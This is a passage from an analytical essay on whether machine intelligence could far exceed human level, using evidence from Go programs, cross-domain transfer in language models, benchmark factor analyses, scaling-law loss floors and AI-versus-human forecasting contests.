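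Whether the returns to computation diminish depends on the scale. On the Elo scale they do, because each further 500 points takes ten times as much computation as the last. But as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, Elo is a logarithm of an underlying playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A lead of 500 Elo points means odds of about 18 to 1. By this measure, ten times the computation multiplies strength by about 18, so the returns are increasing. Felten's conclusion that much cleverer designers would produce only slightly better designs depends on Elo points being the right unit, and nobody knows the right unit for machine design.

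### How far the ceiling lies above people

A match in July 2026 gives a rough idea of the gap between programs and people in Go. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest program, with a head start of two extra stones in each. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values that head start at about 18 points. Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a person might need six stones.

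Three games are not much evidence, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same handicap. He also noticed that the program did not take desperate risks when it was behind, so a handicap match may understate its strength. Still, the result suggests that the best program is better than the best person by about 18 points on a board with 361 places to play.

A margin as small as eighteen points would almost always decide an even game. Elo ratings count only wins and losses, so a small difference in quality of play can produce a very large rating gap. AlphaGo Zero's lead of about 1,450 Elo points over AlphaGo Lee, which had already beaten Lee Sedol, implies that it would lose only about one game in 4,000 to that version. The ceiling on quality of play could therefore be fairly close to human level and still leave people with practically no chance of beating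 a program that reaches it.

The 18 points also measure only the distance to KataGo, and perfect play could be much further away. Even on a small 9×9 board, where KataGo calculates very deeply, its judgments are not completely settled. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most openings the program had judged drawn stayed that way after further analysis, but its assessment of some other variations changed a lot.

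Human players have also improved. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if people had not spent ten years training with AI. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) credits game programs with ideas that changed how experts play. Professionals had studied Go intensively for centuries and still improved once programs showed them new moves, so any plateau they had reached before 2016 was due to their methods rather than to the game or human ability.

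### Practice without outside data

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go work as a perfect simulator. They determine which moves are legal, what position follows each one, and who has won, and a computer can apply them almost instantly and without error. Playing against itself also gave the program an opponent of its own strength at every stage, so the games were never too hard or too easy to learn from. Its longer training run included 29 million games, about 160 times as many as a person would finish by playing ten a day for fifty years.

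Self-play also works in games with hidden information. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players see only the parts of the map near their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an agent that ranked first in all ten weekly standings during its time on the public ladder. A computer can still simulate the whole game from its rules, even though neither player can see all of it.

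Unlimited practice can still leave gaps in a program's play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that top programs could lose in unusual positions involving a ring of stones, and one of the researchers learned to win this way without a computer's help. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, but in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues found new attacks that beat this defence and two others. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an opponent that reasons the same way rarely creates the positions that would expose a shared mistake.

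*Limits to Learning* makes a more general objection. It accepts that AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience in days, but attributes this to the virtually unlimited data from self-play. Outside games, it argues, new knowledge comes from trying things and mostly failing, and a larger model can't make up for missing observations. It supports this with the scaling laws of language models, in which larger models and more data both reduce error, but only towards a floor. If this is right, Go is a misleading example for forecasting superintelligence.

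Domains vary a great deal in how easily and reliably a learner can check its attempts, and this is the important difference between them. A computer can work out the result of a Go move exactly and with very little computation, but nobody can do the same for a new drug or a factory. A reader of Lee's essay replies that the physical world also follows rules, so it differs from chess only in size. That is true in principle, but it doesn't make attempts in the physical world as easy to check.

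Mathematics comes closest to Go. In a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's method with Lean. Together with a second system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof had practised on about a million problems from human sources, and checking proofs doesn't show which problems are worthwhile. It also gives a program little to learn from when every attempt fails, whereas every game of self-play produces a result. AlphaProof partly got round this by practising on variations of each competition problem.

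Some programming tasks are similar. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev, another descendant of AlphaZero, found faster routines for sorting short lists, a task where a computer can test both correctness and speed. Larger programs are harder to check, because a program can pass every test and still fail in cases the tests don't cover.

In 2017, Silver and Hassabis named protein folding as a problem that similar techniques might solve. DeepMind later made a breakthrough there with AlphaFold, but the system learned mainly from some 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. No set of rules could have determined with little computation whether a predicted structure was right.

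*Limits to Learning* seems right that success at Go does not carry over to every domain, but it underestimates how far beyond games that success can extend. Where a machine can check the answers, a single system can go beyond what people know without new observations of the world. This weakens Lee's reason for expecting plateaus near human level in those domains, though there could still be a higher ceiling. The domain that matters for Good's loop is the design of AI systems, which falls between those domains and ones that require new observations. A computer can train a new model and score it on a test without a laboratory, but a single trial may take weeks of computing, and a good test score doesn't guarantee a better system.

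## Language models: whether learning in one field improves others

AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, whereas a language model is a single network trained to predict the next piece of text in writing about almost everything. It therefore uses the same internal settings for French literature, chess and rocket design. If learning in one field can improve performance in others, it has a good chance of doing so in a language model. Researchers can also test for this more directly than in people, by training a model further on one subject and then measuring its performance on the others.

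### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he used chess as his example, saying people are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to search through many lines of play. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

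Hassabis calls a system general if its design could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks both brains and large AI models come close to this. His standard is weaker than universal intelligence, which would mean doing well in every environment that a computer could simulate. He accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some extent. He also finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

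Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues answered in February 2026 that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain with unlimited resources could compute anything, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both arguments seem to prove too little. An ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable, given unlimited memory and the right program, so meeting Hassabis's standard doesn't make a system clever. The limit that Goldfeder and colleagues describe applies to every finite system, including a superintelligence, so it wouldn't keep a superintelligence near human level.

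The practical case for specialization is about limited resources. Organisms with traits for many environments rarely have the ideal combination for any one of them. In machine learning, two tasks can require opposite changes to the same settings, so training on one worsens performance on the other (negative transfer). Goldfeder and colleagues therefore doubt that a system trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a protein specialist such as AlphaFold. They make an exception for systems that specialize internally, such as models that route each query through only some parts of the network. Those parts may not correspond to fields, however. Mistral AI found in 2024 that one such model, Mixtral, used much the same parts for biology papers as for philosophy papers.

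They want a system that can learn to surpass people at any task people do, and they would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Such a system would need a way of learning that works across many fields, which Hassabis could reasonably call general. The two sides may disagree less about learning than about whether one system should have all the resulting skills.

### What "no free lunch" proves

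Both sides mention the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no method beats another when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a version for optimization in 1997. The learning version averages only over cases the learner hasn't seen.

Suppose a test has eight yes/no questions, and a learner sees the answers to five and has to predict the other three. Eight answer keys are still possible. For each unseen question, the answer is yes in four of those keys and no in the other four, so any set of predictions gets an average of 1.5 out of 3 correct across the eight keys. A method that looks for patterns does no better on average than one that guesses or one that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds.

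The theorem depends on counting every answer key equally, and almost all of them have no compact pattern. Twenty yes/no features give 2^20, or about a million, possible cases and so about 2^1,000,000 possible answer keys. Computer programs of up to 1,000 bits can generate fewer than 2^1,001 of those keys. Problems in physics or medicine presumably are among the rare ones with compact patterns, since otherwise nobody could have learned anything about them. The theorem doesn't rule out one method being best at all such problems.

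The theorem doesn't favour specialists either. Limited capacity can, depending on how much the tasks share, which has to be measured by experiment. Suppose a network has 100 units of capacity and each of two tasks needs 60. If the tasks have nothing in common, they need 120 units in total, so the network can't do both perfectly. But if 30 of the 60 units can serve both tasks, the total falls to 90 and both fit.

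### One factor in the scores

Models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings across benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the models are in the same order on both. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

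Researchers extract a common factor, much as psychologists do with human test scores, to find out how much of this pattern a single dimension can explain. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, several of which imitate paid professional work. The simplest method has three steps.

1. Rescale every benchmark to have a variance of 1, so the twelve together have a total variance of 12.
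2. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This is the first principal component.
3. Look for another weighted sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and compare its size with what random data would produce.

The first component had a variance of 9.53, or 79.4% of the total. If all twelve benchmarks correlated with each other at the average of 0.79, it would be about 9.7 (1 + 11 × 0.79). The second component had a variance of 0.91. Random data of the same shape can easily produce a second component of up to 1.57, so only the first component counted as a dimension under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

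Principal components mix the variance that benchmarks share with the variance specific to each. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a factor model separates the two by giving each benchmark its own error term. Zhu extracted three factors this way, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared.

Other studies also find that one factor explains most of the variance, though its share differs. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put the share at almost 70% and found up to three dimensions above the level of chance. The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used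 only five benchmarks and 19 models. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between one coding test and one test of difficult general knowledge, though with so few models this may be due to chance.

Epoch AI found a lower share, about half, and examined the rest. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second component of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and completing long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The component was named after Anthropic's Claude because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. A later comparison, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found the same two tendencies in most generations of Claude, but the gap in mathematics had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

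### Correlation without transfer

A common factor doesn't show that learning in one field helps with another. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer language models are usually trained with more computing power and data, and developers add data for mathematics, coding and science at the same time. Models' scores in mathematics and poetry could therefore both improve every year and correlate almost perfectly, even if nothing learned in one field helped with the other.

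Adjusting for models' age or size helps test whether these differences explain the common factor. Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict and extracted the factors again. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the true drop could be anywhere from zero to 33 points. Kearns adjusted for size on an older leaderboard, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Age and size therefore seem to explain some of the common factor but not most of it. The rest could come from transfer, or from some developers having better data and more money for everything.

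Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent world, there are many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, since heavy investment in coding did not make the models exceptional at mathematics. A developer with enough money could still improve every score in that world, but it would have to pay for most of the improvements separately.

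### Training on one subject and testing the others

A controlled experiment can separate the two possibilities better than a leaderboard. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a medium-sized open model, on mathematics alone in two ways. In imitation, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and training made it more likely to repeat whatever had led to a correct final answer. The table gives percentage scores, and those for imitation come from the version with long written reasoning.

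| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
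| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods produced large gains in mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised the scores on every other test in the table, while imitation lowered four of them. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than twenty existing models, although those also differed in many other ways. They think imitation moves the model further from its original behaviour. Their measurements support this, since imitation changed the model's internal activity and word choice more than reinforcement learning did.

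These effects are much larger than any that brain training has had on people, but much of the improvement may not be transfer. Before this training, the model had mostly learned to continue text, and it may have known many things it could not yet put into a usable answer. Planning alone accounts for about two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning model's gain across the four reasoning tests outside mathematics, and the planning score started at only 10.7%.

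A smaller experiment makes this explanation more plausible. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one field at a time, then tested each resulting model on all four fields. The gains are in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
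| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. Puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie are unlikely to teach that much algebra. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training had already included a great deal of mathematics, and that practice in almost anything helped the model use it. The science results point the same way. Guessing would get 25% on the four-option questions, but the models started at around 10%, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics, they still scored below 20%.

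For logic and puzzles, the table looks much more like the human evidence, probably because the original training included little of either, so there was less hidden skill to bring out. Training on logic raised the logic score to nearly 98%, while training on any other subject never raised it above 33%.

Training on a second subject can also lower a model's performance on the first. A model that scored 38.3% in science fell to 25.4% after further training on mathematics, but a model trained on mathematics first and science second reached 40.8%. The order shouldn't matter that much if training on either subject simply improved one general ability.

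### When transfer turns into forgetting

The advantage of reinforcement learning is also less dependable than it first looked. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's scores rose while the other's fell. One possible reason is that this version of Gemma had already learned to answer questions and follow instructions, so more practice in answering could help it less and harm it more.

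Cheng and colleagues explain transfer and forgetting with the same mechanism. In their account, a model chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and training mainly changes the choice. Suppose a model uses strategy A 60% of the time on a new task, B 30% and C 10%, and that mathematics training has rewarded A and B equally. In the limit of their theory, the model stops using C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so A rises to 60/90 = 67% and B to 30/90 = 33%. The model then does better on the new task if it needs A, despite having learned nothing about the task, but always fails if it needs C.

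The experiments fit this picture fairly well. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. The trained model was often more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. There were exceptions, including a puzzle that the original model almost never solved, where success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

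About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model may still have been capable of these strategies, because one that it used 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts in 44% of cases (0.95¹⁶). So training on mathematics can raise scores in another field while adding little to what the model could already do there.

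The effect of imitation on other skills may also depend on whose answers the model imitates. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen and Gemma both learned from solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and Gemma forgot far more. *ROSS* (2026) trained a newer Qwen model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. This was also imitation, but it raised the model's scores on two programming tests and one instruction-following test.

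Two other experiments tested skills that depend less on a subject's content. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models practised choosing the best of several proposed answers. Practice on mathematics improved their choices in programming, but practice on programming did little for their choices in mathematics. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes models that practised using a teacher's comments on mathematics problems. They then made better use of feedback on programming, though their first attempts at programming were no better than before.

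This last result matters most for Good's loop because the model had become better at learning in a field where it had not practised, unlike the people in the brain-training studies. It is still a modest example, since mathematics and programming are closely related and what the model learned from feedback lasted only as long as the conversation.

### The floor in the scaling law

The most basic measure of a language model, its loss, seems to directly support the second premise, that knowledge levels off. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 99% gives 0.01.

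In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their average loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (adjustable settings) in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the floor, and the other two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts and found that these constants fitted it poorly. They estimated E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2,085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

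The table applies both sets to DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| | 2022 constants | 2024 correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Term for model size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Term for data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with ten times the size and data | 1.81 | 1.89 |

Returns diminish steeply with either set of constants. With the corrected constants, halving the distance to the floor takes about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much text, and so roughly fifty times the computation. The curve is the capped learner's curve turned upside down, and *Limits to Learning* bases its case against bigger models on it.

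The floor on loss does not limit how capable a model can become. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can know, for example, whether a stranger's next sentence will begin with "Yesterday" or "My". A model at the floor would still predict everything that can be predicted, including things far beyond any person's ability. A list of large numbers followed by their prime factors is also text, and predicting it perfectly requires factoring the numbers. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even quite small language models predict text better than people do.

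The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with hard problems. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult reasoning step, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 50% to 99%. The average loss falls by only (0.69 − 0.01)/1,000, or about 0.0007, but the chance of solving a problem with ten such steps would rise from about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) to about 90% (0.99¹⁰).

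Finally, the constants describe how well models predict one mixture of text. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead, so its progress follows a different curve. Cheng and colleagues show that two formulas can both approximate this progress over a limited range. One levels off and the other keeps rising, like the curves of the two invented learners. How well each formula predicted later training depended on the problems used for training and testing.

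### Strange intelligence

Current models are still not equally good at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect them to stay uneven, with superhuman ability in some areas and mistakes in others that hardly any person would make. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. Because there are very many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to weight them, any single score for general intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice of weights.

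On this view, one absurd failure is weak evidence of a system's overall ability. Changes to a picture too small for people to notice can make an image program mistake one object for another, but people have optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that humans lack general intelligence. The weakness of top Go programs against rings of stones could be a similar blind spot. A single success is also weak evidence, because a language model can score above the human average on an IQ test without having the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

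This seems hard to reconcile with the strong common factor in benchmark scores. When Zhu predicted each of the four work-like benchmarks from the other eleven, a plain average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and a three-factor version accounted for only 81%. A single number therefore loses fairly little when used to rank language models against each other.

A single factor works less well for comparing a model with a person than for comparing models with one another. If three models score 90, 95 and 99 on one test and 20, 40 and 60 on another, their scores correlate almost perfectly, so a single factor describes all three. A person who scores 50 on the first test and 95 on the second doesn't fit anywhere on that scale. The factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can be very strong even if all of them share a weakness that people don't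 have.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this kind of mixture is much more likely than a superintelligence that surpasses people in virtually every field. That would count against the usual forecast, but not necessarily against Good's loop. Poor manual dexterity might hardly slow the loop, while a weakness in choosing experiments could slow it a great deal. That weakness would barely show in a model's average benchmark score.

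## Forecasting world events: where chance limits any forecaster

Elections, wars and prices, like text, are partly unpredictable, and some sceptics of superintelligence think people already forecast them about as well as anything could. If the sceptics are right, AI will soon run out of room to improve at forecasting, and perhaps in many other domains.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to far surpass people, as it did in chess, in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they think chance makes a large error unavoidable and people are already close to the lowest error possible. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and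 have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

François Chollet made a broader claim in March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet thinks intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and that people wrongly picture it as something like height, which could always be greater. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where more work hardly changes a ball that is already nearly round. The idea of a ratio comes from his 2019 paper. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. Chollet accepts that clever people are not quite at the bound. Machines have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of that from tools.

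### The error that no forecaster can remove

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens (70%) | Score if it doesn't (30%) | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
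| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

For a true probability p and a forecast f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Chollet's nearly round ball corresponds to a forecaster whose second term is almost zero. A forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off adds only 0.01 to their expected score. If the irreducible error is 0.21, perfect judgment would lower their score only from 0.22 to 0.21.

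The floor of 0.21 applies only to forecasters who know nothing more about the event. Suppose the question is whether a government will survive the year, and half of all governments in this position have a secret deal with another party. Those with a deal survive 90% of the time and those without one survive 50% of the time, which averages out at 70%. A forecaster who knows whether there is a deal faces a floor of 0.09 if there is one and 0.25 if there isn't, or 0.17 on average. Knowing this one fact therefore lowers the floor by 0.04, compared with the 0.01 improvement from perfect judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction thus depends on AI not having much more useful information than trained people do.

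Nobody can observe the floor directly, because each event happens only once. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that forecasters learn what happened but never what the right probability was. Luck also hides differences in skill. If every question were like the one in the table, distinguishing a perfect forecaster from one who always said 0.6 would take about 340 questions, the number at which the average difference between their scores reaches two standard errors.

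In some domains, chance sets no limit on accuracy. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts forecasting with mathematics, where nothing is random and a perfect system would give the right answer with complete confidence.

### AI forecasters against people

AI systems have overtaken the general public at forecasting world events, but as of October 2025 they still trailed superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. ForecastBench compares all three groups on a regularly updated set of questions about future events. In late 2024, the public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower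 is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would catch up in late 2026.

A specialized system seems to have caught up sooner. *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) reports that its system equalled the superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, the system was less accurate than the market price. But combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the market had not yet reached the lowest error that chance allows.

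In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

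Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that announcement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, mostly working alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. The Institute itself says that its extrapolation from 2024 is becoming less reliable.

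AI systems may also copy the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the market price by 11 August 2026. Parity between AI systems and superforecasters on market questions may therefore mean only that both did about as well as the price.

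The forecasting website Metaculus has a more recent comparison. Its professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same new questions as AI systems (bots), and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's scores against the Pro team. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. On yes/no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for what actually happened divided by the Pro team's. The third column uses this formula to show the probability the bots would have given, on average, where the Pros gave 70%.

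| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | No |

The gap between the bots and the Pros nearly closed from mid-2025 to spring 2026, but the spring comparison had only 99 questions, too few to show who is ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the spring gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, the bots' equivalent could have been anywhere from about 67% to 72%. Metaculus warns against calling this a tie. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

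Nine of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027.

### The first AI win in a Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest that anyone can enter. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The contest had hundreds of entrants, and its questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the size of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. His system beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

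Winning one Cup takes luck as well as skill. If twenty of a hundred equally good entrants were AIs, an AI would win about one Cup in five by chance. Three AIs in the top five is better evidence of skill, since chance alone would produce that result only about 5% of the time under the same assumptions. AIs had also done well before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) notes that Preseen, an AI forecasting company its author works with, came third in the spring Cup. He still describes such tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

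A high rank can also reflect how many questions an entrant answered, because many people answer only a few. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 23rd out of 539 in the autumn 2025 Cup. Only 42 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 23rd among them, slightly below the middle.

The September win shows that an AI can outscore hundreds of people who forecast as a hobby or a profession. It is much weaker evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns trained people and especially teams. The Cup's human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. None of these contests set an AI against skilled people who could talk to each other. The Cup's entrants competed as individuals, and the Pro team's forecast on yes/no questions in the other Metaculus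 tournament was the median of its members' forecasts.

The prediction has held so far because AI has matched people but not outperformed them. But AI would also match people shortly before it pulled ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large a lead would count as meaningful, and they were unsure how much allowance to make for people's poor calibration (confidence that doesn't match how often they are right). The prediction also depends on what counts as a simple automated tool. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, treats his firm's AI like another professional forecaster. If human teams can use AI this way, they will rarely fall far behind it, and the prediction would be almost impossible to refute.

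### How much room is left

Daniel Reeves, who co-authored a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks forecasters may already be near the limit. In that study, the markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for sports results, and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* and puts the chance that AI will far outperform the best human forecasters at about 70%.

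Alexander's main objection is that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for example by capping teams' salaries to keep them evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was about 0.21, only 0.04 better than always saying 50%. The Metaculus Pros score about 0.12, which is 0.13 better than always saying 50%. A floor based on sports would therefore have ruled out scores that people already achieve on world events.

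Alexander also makes three guesses about how well the best possible AI could forecast, based on earlier improvements in forecasting and chess. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen, his guesses imply that the AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. If the AI were well calibrated, its Brier score on such questions would be between 0.23 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. He admits that much of this is rough calculation. But if he's roughly right, AI could improve a good deal on today's forecasts and still be wrong very often.

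Small improvements in accuracy can be worth a lot to someone who acts on them repeatedly. If an event has a 70% chance and the market prices it at 60%, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents and is worth 70 cents on average. The expected return is 17%, even though the two forecasts differ by only 0.01 in expected Brier score. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI forecaster would earn.

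There is also some evidence of mistakes that better judgment could correct. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Chance alone should produce errors in both directions, although the yearly underestimates may all be a single repeated mistake. The article also lists kinds of forecast that researchers have barely tested, including forecasts over decades and forecasts of a particular policy's effects.

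### Chaos and the cost of another day

Some events are hard to predict even though chance plays no part in them. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, the present fully determines the future, but tiny errors in measuring the present keep growing.

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error has grown 128-fold. The forecast lasts seven doublings, or fourteen days. Halving the initial error adds only two days. If measurement errors are independent, halving the initial error by averaging takes four times as many measurements, so each added day doubles the data needed. Ten more days would take about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as much data.

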